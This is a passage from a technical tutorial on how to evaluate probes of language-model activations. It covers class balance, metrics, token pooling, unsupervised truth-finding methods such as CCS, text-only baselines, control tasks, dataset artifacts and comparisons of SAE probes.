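An experimenter can rebalance the task by keeping only 1,900 negatives, about 633 from each of the other topics. Always answering "no" then gives 50% accuracy, and always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 0.67. A probe with an F1 of 0.67 is therefore well above the baseline in the unbalanced version but no better than a constant answer in the balanced one. In general, always answering "yes" gives an F1 of $2\pi/(1+\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of items that are positive.

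The class ratio also changes the F1 of a probe that has really learned something. Suppose a probe finds 90% of the positives and wrongly flags 10% of the negatives. Its accuracy is 90% at any ratio, but its F1 varies widely:

| Share of positives | Accuracy of always "no" | F1 of always "yes" | F1 of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 11% | 89% | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 25% | 75% | 0.40 | 0.82 |
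| 50% | 50% | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The 11% row gives the share of positives in three of the collections that Gurnee and colleagues built, which cover human languages, programming languages and the origin of documents and have nine classes each. Their tasks on a person's sex have 50% positives, so a lower F1 for French than for "female" would not show that the model represents French less clearly. They chose F1 because they cared more about the positive class, and they report that the Matthews correlation gave largely the same results.

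AUC avoids this problem because it compares one positive with one negative at a time, so the probe in the table has the same AUC in every row. Kantamneni and colleagues varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, using the same share in training and testing. The baseline AUC is 0.5 at every ratio.

An experimenter can instead keep all the negatives and give the rarer class more weight in training, as Gurnee and colleagues did. When positives are rare, this raises recall but lowers precision. It also distorts the probe's probabilities. If a probe trained with the two classes weighted to count equally gives a news item a 50% chance of being about business, but only a quarter of all items are, the correct figure is 25%. The distortion has little effect on AUC, but anyone who uses the probe as a detector has to move the cut-off.

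### How an average hides a hard pair

The one-versus-rest AUC for Business is the chance that a random Business item scores above a random item from the other three topics. Because those topics are equally large, the negative is equally likely to come from each, and the AUC is a plain average:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{rest}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\text{AUC}_{\text{World}} + \text{AUC}_{\text{Sports}} + \text{AUC}_{\text{Sci/Tech}}\right)$$

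Each term on the right compares Business with one other topic, using the same probe's scores. Suppose the value is 0.80 for Sci/Tech and 0.99 for each of the other two topics. The overall score is then 0.93, which suggests a good probe, even though the probe ranks a Sci/Tech item above a Business item in one out of five comparisons. If a better method raised the Sci/Tech value to 0.90, the overall score would rise only to 0.96.

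A hard pair is even easier to miss when there are more classes. In DBpedia-14, a class that scores 0.80 against one similar class and 0.99 against each of the other twelve would score 0.98 overall.

When the negative classes differ in size, each pairwise AUC is weighted by that class's share of the negatives. If half of the negatives were Sci/Tech items and the rest came equally from World and Sports, the same Business probe would score 0.90. It would score 0.99 if there were no Sci/Tech negatives and 0.80 if all the negatives were Sci/Tech. An experimenter can report the pairwise values without training another probe, because the existing one has already scored every item.

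### Which negatives the conversion leaves in

SAEBench limits each task to five classes. This keeps the class ratios comparable, but it leaves out most of the possible negatives when a dataset has many classes, such as the 28 occupations in Bias in Bios. Identifying nurses is much harder if the other classes include physicians than if they include only occupations like architect and painter, but the task would have the same name either way.

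An advantage of taking negatives from the same dataset is that they usually share the positives' style. Every negative in the AG News sport task is a news item, so a probe can't succeed by recognising news prose, as it could if the negatives were random web pages. However, the dataset's only writing about sport is news, so a successful probe may detect match reports but miss a text message about a tennis lesson.

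As with the probe for politicians, the negative examples should include whatever tends to accompany the concept. Gurnee and colleagues suggest using precision and recall to check whether a probe has found a property broader or narrower than the label. High recall with low precision can mean that the neurons respond to a more general property, or to several unrelated ones. If precision is high but recall is low, the neurons may respond to something more specific, such as French nouns rather than French in general. These patterns are only hints, because moving the cut-off also trades precision for recall.

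Conversion can introduce differences between the positives and negatives that have nothing to do with the classes. In the AG News tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, a latent apparently succeeded by detecting length, so it is worth comparing the lengths of the positives and negatives before training a probe.

### Where to cut the text

The end of a text must be intact for a probe that reads the last token, so Kantamneni and colleagues shortened long texts by removing text from the start. Cutting from the end would have left an arbitrary mid-sentence word as the last token of a long text, while a short text would still have ended in a full stop. A probe could have used this difference to tell long texts from short ones.

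Gurnee and colleagues took a random excerpt from each long parliamentary document, partly because the opening might reveal which country the speaker came from. The choice of excerpt makes little difference for AG News, because most of its items are short.

### One token or all of them

Kantamneni and colleagues mostly use the last token, whereas SAEBench averages each latent over all tokens except the special ones that mark the beginning, end and padding of a text. Some SAEs were never trained on these special tokens.

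For a linear probe, averaging amounts to letting each token vote. If $h_t$ is the activation at token $t$ of a text with $T$ tokens, then

$$w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\right) + b = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(w \cdot h_t + b\right)$$

Averaging over tokens suits topic labels, since many words in a football report indicate sport. It works much less well for a property that appears at only one place in the text, because in a 40-token text the decisive token contributes a fortieth of the score.

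Another option is to take each latent's largest value in the text, which records whether the latent responded strongly at any point. Karvonen and colleagues tried this in SAEBench and found that averaging was slightly more accurate. Taking the maximum makes less sense for raw activations, because a single number in an activation usually has no meaning of its own. Kantamneni and colleagues found that it worked poorly for raw activations.

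They also tested a probe that learns which tokens to read:

$$s = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t \,(v \cdot h_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_{u=1}^{T} e^{q \cdot h_u}}$$

The weights $q$ determine how much each token counts, and $v$ determines what the probe extracts from it. If one token has a much higher $q \cdot h_t$ than the others, the probe's output depends almost entirely on that token. If $q \cdot h_t$ is the same for every token, the probe averages over all tokens equally.

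The choice of tokens can change which method appears to win. When SAE probes and ordinary probes both read the last token, the SAE probes won on 2.2% of the datasets. On 60 datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues then gave the SAE probes the largest value of each latent over the whole text, while the ordinary probes still read only the last token. The SAE probes' share of wins rose to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% once both kinds of probe could use either the last token or a method that used all the tokens, so much of the apparent advantage came from using more of the text.

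Training a classifier on activations from one fixed position can also make it generalise badly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues found this when they trained their verbalisers, which they call activation oracles, on yes/no questions made from classification datasets. The oracles did badly on other positions and inputs, so the researchers took each training activation from a random position one to five tokens before the end.

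The oracles received a single activation in two-thirds of these examples because a long run of activations would let them use an easier strategy, reconstructing the text and then classifying it as any language model could. A correct answer would then show that the activations preserve the words, but not that the original model had worked out the label.

### Turning labels into true or false statements

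One-versus-rest needs a separate probe for each class. Another conversion attaches a candidate label to each text, and the probe classifies that label as correct or incorrect, so a single probe can cover topics, sentiment and inference. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) used this conversion to look for a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones, without using labels in training.

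"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" uses ten datasets, including AG News, DBpedia-14, IMDb film reviews and RTE. For sentiment, the two candidate answers are "positive" and "negative". For AG News, the paper pairs the correct topic with one of the three wrong ones, chosen at random, and lists the two in random order as choice 1 and choice 2. One of the eight prompt wordings is a question about which section of a newspaper the article would appear in, which is probably close to how the labels arose.

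The model processes each item twice, once followed by each of the two answers. Sport may be choice 1 for one item and choice 2 for the next, so the topic alone doesn't determine which version is correct. The probe has to detect whether the attached answer fits the item.

Let $h^+$ and $h^-$ be the activations at the end of the two versions. Burns and colleagues first subtracted the average of all the $h^+$ from each $h^+$, and did the same for the $h^-$, so that the probe could not simply detect which answer was attached. A linear probe then gave each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$. They called the method Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) and trained the probe to minimise the average over all items of

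$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1, since exactly one of the two answers should be correct. A probe could satisfy it by always giving both answers a probability of 0.5, so the second term pushes the smaller probability towards zero.

This loss does not determine which side of the direction means "true", because swapping the two sides gives equally consistent probabilities. For each test set, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy. This choice uses the test labels, so it slightly inflates accuracy when the method is close to guessing. On 400 test items, independent coin tosses scored this way would average about 52%.

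The comparison covered six models, but the averages leave out one that had been trained on nine of the ten datasets:

| Method | Labels in training? | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | No | 62.8 |
| Model's own answers, adjusted so that each answer is equally common | No | 67.2 |
| CCS | No | 71.2 |
| Logistic regression on both activations | Yes | 83.7 |

CCS did better on average than the models' adjusted answers, though it did worse for one of the five models. A direction learned from Amazon reviews alone averaged 71.8% accuracy when Burns and colleagues applied it to the other datasets, which suggests it was not specific to sentiment. Taking the direction in which the differences between $h^+$ and $h^-$ vary most gave 70.1%, so most of the success may come from the paired texts and little from the consistency requirement.

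### Whatever feature is most prominent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that many features besides truth satisfy the CCS loss perfectly. Take any yes/no property of the items, such as whether a review has an even number of words, and let $f$ be 1 if an item has it and 0 if not. A probe with $p^+ = f$ and $p^- = 1 - f$ has a loss of

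$$\left[f - (1 - (1 - f))\right]^2 + \min(f, 1 - f)^2 = 0$$

The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can find such a solution. The probe must respond in opposite ways to the two versions of each item, so the activations would have to combine the property with the attached answer, and experiments are needed to test whether they do.

In one experiment with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the film-review prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Two standard methods for finding structure in unlabelled data separated the prompts by the added word and did no better than chance on sentiment. CCS gave mixed results across 50 random starting points, but many runs identified the added word perfectly.

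A more realistic version inserted the opinion of a character called Alice about the review, which was randomly positive or negative. The methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the methods found a representation of her beliefs. The methods might have detected only whether the answer at the end repeated the word in Alice's opinion.

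An experiment with DBpedia-14 avoided that problem because Alice never gave an opinion on the item in question. Instead, the prompt included worked examples in which she misclassified texts about companies, because she disliked capitalism, and classified all other texts correctly. Almost half of the CCS runs gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but did well on the other topics. The two standard methods remained accurate on companies.

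Logistic regression with labels worked well in all these experiments. Labels determine which of several prominent features the probe learns to use, as long as those features predict different labels for some of the training items. Without labels, a probe may be accurate on AG News or IMDb only because the right answer happened to be the most prominent difference between the paired texts.

### Questions for activation oracles

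Karvonen, Chua and colleagues also turned labels into questions, but used the correct answers in training. The first model reads only the text, and the oracle receives that model's activations along with a separate question, such as whether the article is about sport. An ordinary probe on those activations could not answer a question that varies between examples, because the activations contain no information about the question.

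Most of their source datasets pair each text only with its correct label. To get "no" answers, they replaced the label with a wrong one in a random half of the examples, choosing at random when there were several wrong labels. They then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 20 versions of the question for each task, so that the oracle would not depend on a particular wording. Each task has about as many "yes" as "no" answers, so always giving the same answer scores about 50%.

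Two of the sources needed no replacement: a collection of true and false statements, and the inference dataset SNLI, which already contains both kinds of example. With SNLI, the first model receives the premise, but the oracle can read the hypothesis directly in the question. The hypothesis alone is often enough to predict the label, so an oracle could learn to answer many of these questions without using the activations.

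Choosing incorrect labels at random can also miss pairs of classes that are hard to tell apart. One AG News example reports that a Kentucky company founded by a chemistry researcher has won a grant to study peptides, and the question is whether it is about sport. Asking whether it is about business or science would be a much better test, though the answer might be debatable.

In a balanced sample of AG News, half of the items are from Business or Sci/Tech. Half of the questions about those items use a wrong label, and a third of those wrong labels name the other topic in the pair. An oracle that can't tell the two topics apart, and answers "yes" to either, would be wrong on only one question in twelve and score about 92%. The test sets have 250 examples each, so only about 21 AG News examples would test this distinction. A model that guessed whenever the choices were Business and Sci/Tech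 would also score about 92% on the two-choice questions of Burns and colleagues.

Putting a label into words can change its meaning. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues reuse a task that labels whether a headline dates from Obama's presidency, but they ask whether the headline is about Barack Obama. If they kept the original labels, the expected answer for a 2011 headline about an earthquake in Japan would be "yes", and an oracle that correctly answered "no" would be marked wrong.

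## What the words alone give away

Even after an experimenter has chosen the labels, negatives and tokens, a probe's score reflects both what the language model has computed and what could be predicted from the text alone. To separate the two, researchers train other classifiers on the same items and compare the scores. *From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) reports an unusually complete set of these controls on one dataset.

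### Ten emotions

EmpatheticDialogues is a crowdsourced collection of conversations about emotional situations. Bollepally and colleagues took 400 short descriptions from it for each of ten emotions. For example, "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball" is labeled "angry", and "Passing of my mother" is labeled "devastated". They ran the texts through Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, averaged the activations over all tokens and trained a linear probe at each layer. They chose layer 11 using only the training texts, then scored its probe on 800 held-out texts.

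| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | What a higher probe score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing among ten equal classes | 10.0 | That the probe has learned nothing |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6 | Some faults in the procedure |
| Word counts | 54.6 | That vocabulary alone explains the whole score |
| Probe on token embeddings | 54.5 | The same, even with help from pretrained word vectors |
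| Layer-11 probe | 63.6 | |

If the classes differed in size, the minimum score to beat would come from always predicting the most common label instead of guessing at random. For the shuffled-label control, the researchers randomly reassigned the training labels and repeated the whole procedure. A score well above 10% would have revealed a mistake, such as choosing the layer by its test score.

The word-count classifier is a logistic regression that gives extra weight to words found in few texts. It achieves 83% of the probe's improvement over guessing, without a language model. If the paper had reported only the probe's 63.6% and the 10% from guessing, readers would probably have credited Llama with far more than it contributed.

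Token embeddings are the fixed vectors that a model looks up before its first layer. They carry no context, so a linear probe on their average is a word-count classifier in disguise. If token $v$ has the embedding $e_v$ and occurs $n_v$ times in a text of $T$ tokens, the probe's score is

$$w \cdot \bar{h} + b = \sum_{v} \frac{n_v}{T}\,(w \cdot e_v) + b$$

Each token therefore contributes a fixed amount wherever it occurs. Unlike plain counts, embeddings give similar words similar vectors, so the probe can use a word that never appeared in its training texts. This advantage evidently did not help here.

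The remaining nine-point difference is too large to be explained by sampling error, which is about five points either way for a difference between two scores on 800 items. It is the best evidence in the table that the model's processing of context makes emotions easier to read. For example, "passing" indicates a death only when other words support that meaning.

The probe's gain over word counts depends on which emotions are being compared. In two-way tests, the probe distinguished "furious" from "grateful" 98.0% of the time, compared with 87.5% for word counts. For "afraid" and "terrified", the probe scored 60.3% and word counts scored 61.4%. The model may not represent a difference between those two emotions, but the texts may also contain little that separates them, since an event such as a tornado could make someone either afraid or terrified.

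A fair comparison also needs equally good classifiers for the activations and the word counts. When Bollepally and colleagues replaced the layer-11 probe with a cruder method, which assigns each text to the emotion with the nearest average activation, accuracy fell to 52.1%, below that of the word-count classifier.

### Encoders that nobody trained

Word counts show how well vocabulary alone can predict the labels, but a language model's architecture and very long vectors can also help a classifier, even before the model is trained. Wieting and Kiela (2019) measured this on SentEval in *No Training Required*. Their sentence encoders combined pretrained word vectors using random weights that stayed fixed, so only the final classifier learned from the labels. The simplest encoder multiplied each word's 300 numbers by a random matrix to get 4,096 numbers, then pooled the results over the sentence.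 Two others were recurrent networks, which process the words in order.

The table compares them with two trained encoders. SkipThought took around a month to train, and InferSent learned from the labelled inference dataset SNLI.

| Task | Averaged word vectors (%) | Best random encoder (%) | SkipThought (%) | InferSent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 80.0 | 83.0 | 82.9 | 83.5 |
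| Customer reviews | 78.6 | 80.0 | 83.1 | 83.4 |
| Question type | 81.5 | 88.8 | 88.4 | 90.8 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.2 | 76.4 |

Over ten tasks, the best random encoder averaged 1.7 points below InferSent and 0.4 points above SkipThought, which was at a disadvantage because it used older word vectors. Wieting and Kiela conclude that most of the power of such systems came from good word vectors. Training the encoder still helped on some tasks, such as customer reviews.

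A control needs vectors as long as those it is meant to check. On question-type classification, replacing 300 numbers with 4,096 random combinations of them raised the score by seven points. Wieting and Kiela therefore recommend comparing a trained encoder with a random one of the same size. The embedding probe in the emotion study meets this standard, since Llama's embeddings and its layer-11 activations both have 3,072 numbers.

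Random encoders of this kind cannot show how much the pretrained word vectors contribute. An experimenter can randomise those vectors too, but a completely untrained network still gives each token its own vector, so a linear probe on the average of these vectors can roughly count words. A probe on an untrained model should therefore score well above guessing on a topic dataset. The same caution applies to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Heap and colleagues that SAEs trained on random models also produce interpretable features.

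### Random labels and selectivity

A flexible probe can learn the labelling rule largely by itself, using the activations only to identify each word. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this by training probes to predict part-of-speech tags from the first layer of ELMo, an early language model. For their control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

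| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. But the large network also memorises the random tags nearly perfectly, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Dropout, then the most popular way of restraining probes, did not reliably make the networks more selective. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was 0.6 points less accurate than one on the first, but 5.4 points more selective.

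The control works because words recur. A probe that memorises the random label for "dog" in training can use it in the test. Whole texts rarely recur, so if an experimenter shuffles labels across whole texts, memorising them does not help with new texts, and even an enormous network will score close to chance. The 10.6% in the emotion study is therefore not evidence that the probe lacks the capacity to memorise. Descriptions of selectivity often do not distinguish between these two controls. Barez and colleagues define a control task only as one with random labels for the inputs, and *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge, shuffles the labels ten times and calls the resulting difference in accuracy selectivity.

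One can adapt the original idea to whole texts by giving random labels to recurring groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Activations from early steps succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations at the same position one random label. Another shuffles the real labels within each position, so that only position helps predict the label. The real probes beat this second control by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in another.

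The equivalent for AG News would be to shuffle the topic labels among items of similar length. A probe that uses only length would score just as well afterward, so a small drop in the score would reveal such a probe.

Hewitt and Liang assume that a probe's score on random tags depends only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges this. Its prompting method scored 74.5% on random tags, about 20 points below its score on real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the paper, though another test there suggested the opposite. The paper proposes that the representations may themselves contain information that helps predict the random tags. This is plausible because each random tag depends only on the word's identity, which is easier to read from some layers than from others. Low selectivity can therefore come from the layer as well as from the probe.

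### Usable information

Accuracy is an awkward unit for these comparisons. A gain of nine points means something different on ten equal classes than on two classes of which one makes up 90% of the items. Usable information, a measure that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2019, puts the comparison in bits. It starts from a fixed family $\mathcal{V}$ of classifiers, such as all linear probes on a given layer. Each classifier $f$ assigns probabilities to the labels, either from the input $X$ or from an empty input $\varnothing$:

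$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\right], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right]$$

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The infimum corresponds to the best classifier in the family, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over items. Suppose a yes/no task has classes of equal size, so that $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is 1 bit. If the best classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 on every item, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is 0.32 bits and the usable information is 0.68 bits. If the input is irrelevant to the label, the usable information is zero regardless of the class sizes.

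*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) explains the measure using encryption as an example. Encrypting a film review removes none of its information about the reviewer's opinion, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But an ordinary classifier can no longer use that information. Conversely, the layers of a language model can put information into a form that a linear probe can use.

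Ethayarajh and colleagues use the measure to compare datasets. A dataset is difficult for a family of models if it contains little information that those models can use. To estimate this, the researchers trained one model on the texts and another on empty inputs, then compared the two on held-out items. For BERT, the inference dataset SNLI was easier than MNLI, which has the same three labels, and CoLA looked harder than both. This kind of difficulty depends on the model family as well as the dataset, so a dataset that is easy for BERT may be hard for a linear probe on word counts.

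The same method can score single items:

$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y)$$

Here $g$ is the model trained on empty inputs and $g'$ is the one trained on texts. The score is negative if the text makes the model less confident in the given label than the class sizes alone would. The sentence "Wash you!", which CoLA labels as unacceptable, has a score of −4.6 bits. About 30% of CoLA sentences are unacceptable, so BERT must have given that label a probability of about 1%. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of CoLA's lowest-scoring sentences were mislabelled, so the score can help find label errors as well as hard items.

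They also reduced the input to selected features and found that, in a widely used hate-speech dataset by Davidson and colleagues, 50 potentially offensive words contained most of the information that BERT could use. Two of the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled come from the same dataset. A probe could do well on them by detecting a short list of offensive words, even if the model represented nothing more general about hate.

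### What the activations add

Subtracting a baseline score from a probe's score can hide what the activations add. In a balanced yes/no task, suppose word counts determine the label for half the items and give no clue to the rest, while the activations do so only for the other half. Each source alone provides 0.5 bits of information about the label, so the subtraction gives zero, even though the two together provide the full bit.

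*Conditional probing* (2021) avoids this problem by giving the baseline $B$ to both classifiers. With $\phi(X)$ for the activations, the measure is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(\phi(X) \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, \phi(X))$$

In practice, an experimenter trains one probe on the word counts followed by zeros, and another on the word counts followed by the activations. In the example, the second probe gains 0.5 bits. Activations that only repeat the word counts add nothing, but activations that present the same information in a more convenient form, for example by placing synonyms close together, may still add something, because the measure depends on what the chosen family of probes can use.

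The nine-point gain in the emotion study is a simple subtraction, so it might understate what Llama's activations would add to the word counts.

The choice of baseline also matters. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared each probe with the strongest of four baselines. The probes used a model's activations just before it answered a factual question, and some had to predict whether it would refuse or give a wrong answer. With Qwen3-1.7B, all 147 refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mention a year, so a classifier could learn a lot from the year alone. The baselines therefore used the question's words, numerical features of the text, its subject area and its expected difficulty.

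The probe for refusals still beat the best baseline, by 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. But Qwen's probe for whether the answer would be correct beat the baseline by only 2.4 points, which is within the noise. Kazei warns that even useless activations would tend to show a small gain, since the probe's score is the best of 29 layers and the baseline's score is the best of only four classifiers.

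### Full stops and line breaks

A text-only baseline can miss a shortcut if it discards the part of the text that contains the shortcut. In the human-versus-ChatGPT task, the ChatGPT texts more often end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues probed the last token, so their probes could use this difference directly.

An ordinary logistic regression probe seems to have learned this cue. On 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

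Word-count software commonly ignores punctuation and spaces, so on this task a word-count baseline could score well below the probe, and the difference would look like the language model's contribution. A probe on the embedding of the last token would be a much better control, because that embedding depends only on which token comes last. One could also remove the cue by trimming every text and adding the same final character.

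Similar formatting differences are common in this field. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) examined ten collections of human and machine-written scientific texts. A logistic regression on 27 surface features, such as sentence length and the rate of line breaks, reached F1 scores between 0.833 and 0.997, averaged over the two classes. In three of the collections, the human texts were abstracts that kept the short lines of their source files, while most of the machine-written texts had no line breaks. In one of these three, checking for a double space was 99% accurate.

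### Fake news without the news

The ISOT fake-news corpus comes from a lab at the University of Victoria, which describes it as articles from legitimate news sites and from sites that the fact-checking site PolitiFact flagged as unreliable. Reported accuracies for classifiers trained on it are often around 99%. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) audits a popular copy with 21,417 real and 23,481 fake articles.

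Each article has a subject field. Its value is "politicsNews" or "worldnews" for real articles and one of six other values, such as "left-news", for fake ones. A classifier that used only this field reached an F1 of 1.000 on held-out items.

In the texts themselves, the name Reuters appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. The dataset also contains thousands of duplicates, so in a random split 19% of the test articles have an exact copy in the training set. A word-based classifier still scored 0.981 after Verma dropped the subject field, deleted "Reuters" and removed the duplicates, compared with 0.994 when only the subject field was missing.

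Most of the remaining signal seems to be house style, which makes the publishers easy to tell apart. Words like "said" and the names of weekdays predicted real articles, while "video" and "getty" (from picture credits) predicted fake ones. Deleting the 1,000 most heavily weighted words still left an F1 of 0.926, so the signal did not depend on a small group of words. The classifier also needed little data, reaching 0.933 with 543 training articles. A test with shuffled labels gave an AUC of 0.497, about chance, so the procedure itself was sound.

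Verma then applied the trained classifiers to LIAR, a set of short political statements that PolitiFact had rated for truth. Two word-based classifiers and DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57. All three were less accurate than always answering "real". Some of the drop may come from the change in format, because the statements average 18 words and the ISOT articles average 415. But classifiers that had learned anything about truth in general should have done better.

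The suite of 113 tasks includes one called "news_fake", which was almost certainly made from this corpus. Kantamneni and colleagues credit it to the Kaggle user "clmentbisaillon", who also posted the copy that Verma audited. They do not say which fields they used. If the prompts contain only the articles, a probe cannot use the subject field, but it may still be able to use the agency's name and house style. A high probe score on "news_fake" would therefore be poor evidence that Gemma-2-9B represents whether news is true.

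### Equal scores, different reasons

Matching a word-count classifier's score doesn't prove that a probe uses words. A model might form a real concept of sport, and on ordinary news that concept and the vocabulary would nearly always give the same answer, so the probe and the word-count classifier would both score 90% or more. Similarly, single-sentence leakage in inference data shows that a shortcut is available, but not that a given probe uses it.

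Voznyuk and Grabovoy's results support this reply. They trained DeBERTa, a pretrained model, on each collection. On the three collections with the line-break cue, it scored only 0.77 to 0.82, far below the surface features. They explain that some tokenisers discard extra spaces and line breaks, so models that use them never receive the cue.

Comparing the errors of two classifiers gives some evidence of whether they rely on the same cues. If each is 90% accurate and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 1% of items. If they rely on the same cues, the figure can approach 10%. However, any classifier tends to get ambiguous and mislabelled items wrong, so a large overlap only suggests shared cues.

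A much better test is to change only the suspected cue. Voznyuk and Grabovoy rewrapped the lines of machine-written abstracts to look like the human ones, without changing any words. As a placebo, they also reformatted the abstracts in the usual machine style. The human-style formatting reversed 42 to 58% of one public detector's correct decisions, beyond the placebo's effect. The average score from another detector, RADAR, hardly changed. The texts given to both detectors contained the same cue, but only the first detector relied on it heavily.

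An experimenter can test a topic probe the same way, by replacing "coach" and "goal" in a match report with less typical words and checking whether the probe's prediction changes.

Beating a classifier based on word counts does not prove that a model has learned the concept. In Verma's audit, DistilBERT did better than the word-based classifier on a random split, with an F1 of 0.999 compared with 0.991. But when the test articles came from different subject categories than the training articles, DistilBERT's average precision, a measure of how well it ranks fake articles above real ones, fell by 12.9 points, compared with 5.2 for the word-based classifier. DistilBERT had apparently learned the publishers' style more thoroughly.

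No baseline can fix this, because in ISOT a rule based on the publisher and a rule based on truth would label practically every article the same way. Verma suggests collecting true and false articles from the same publisher, for example by using reports the publisher later corrected or retracted.

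## Comparing methods by their average over many datasets

Researchers compare probing methods on large suites of datasets partly because a flaw in one dataset matters less in an average over a hundred. The main example is the suite of 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues used to test whether probes on sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents improve on ordinary probes.

### Adding SAE probes to the toolbox

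Kantamneni and colleagues gave the ordinary side five kinds of classifier:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the directions in which activations vary most
- nearest neighbours, which labels a text like the most similar training texts
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

They tried ten settings of each. The SAE settings used logistic regression on 16 or 128 latents from SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents.

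Taking the best test score from each side would reward whichever side had more attempts. Kantamneni and colleagues instead imitated a researcher who must choose a probe before seeing the test data. For each task, they picked the method with the highest AUC on validation data and recorded its test AUC. They did this with only the ordinary methods $B$ available, and again with the SAE probes $S$ added:

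$$\Delta = \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}(m_{B \cup S}) - \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}(m_B), \qquad m_P = \arg\max_{m \in P} \text{AUC}_{\text{val}}(m)$$

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. An extra option can lower the test score because validation scores are noisy, so a probe can score best on the validation data by luck and then do worse on the test data. With 1,024 training texts, about 205 serve as validation data, and an AUC near 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.02. Including several SAE probes adds to this risk, but the ordinary methods also scored higher when the researchers compared the best probe from each group directly on the test data.

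The researchers expected SAEs to help more when the training data was poor, because a probe has less to learn if a few latents already match the concept. They cut the training set to as few as two texts, varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. The validation labels were also wrong in the flipped-label test, so there they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. SAEs did not raise the average in any of these conditions or in a repeat on Llama-3.1-8B, although they did clearly better on a few of the Llama tasks.

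In some settings, Kantamneni and colleagues selected an SAE probe by validation score on as many as 40 datasets. This is weak evidence for SAEs, because many methods have perfect validation scores when there are very few training texts, and they broke ties in favour of SAEs.

These conditions don't cover every kind of scarcity. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* that earlier studies shrank both classes together or stopped at 5% positives. But someone monitoring a model for rare misbehaviour might have three positives and thousands of negatives. On a spam task with one to ten positives, training with 1,750 negatives instead of a balanced set raised the AUC of Tyagi and Heimersheim's five best probes by an average of 0.045.

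### One win, then nine, then four

The SAE probes' share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6% when only they could use the whole text, and fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could too. Kantamneni and colleagues describe a random sample of 60 datasets but list scores for 46, and the percentages equal 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The listed scores reproduce all three counts if a win means a lead of more than 0.005. By that rule, the four wins in the last comparison were on a common-sense test, questions about people's beliefs, entertainment news and diseases of the digestive system. The biggest lead was on the digestive disease task, which has suspect labels.

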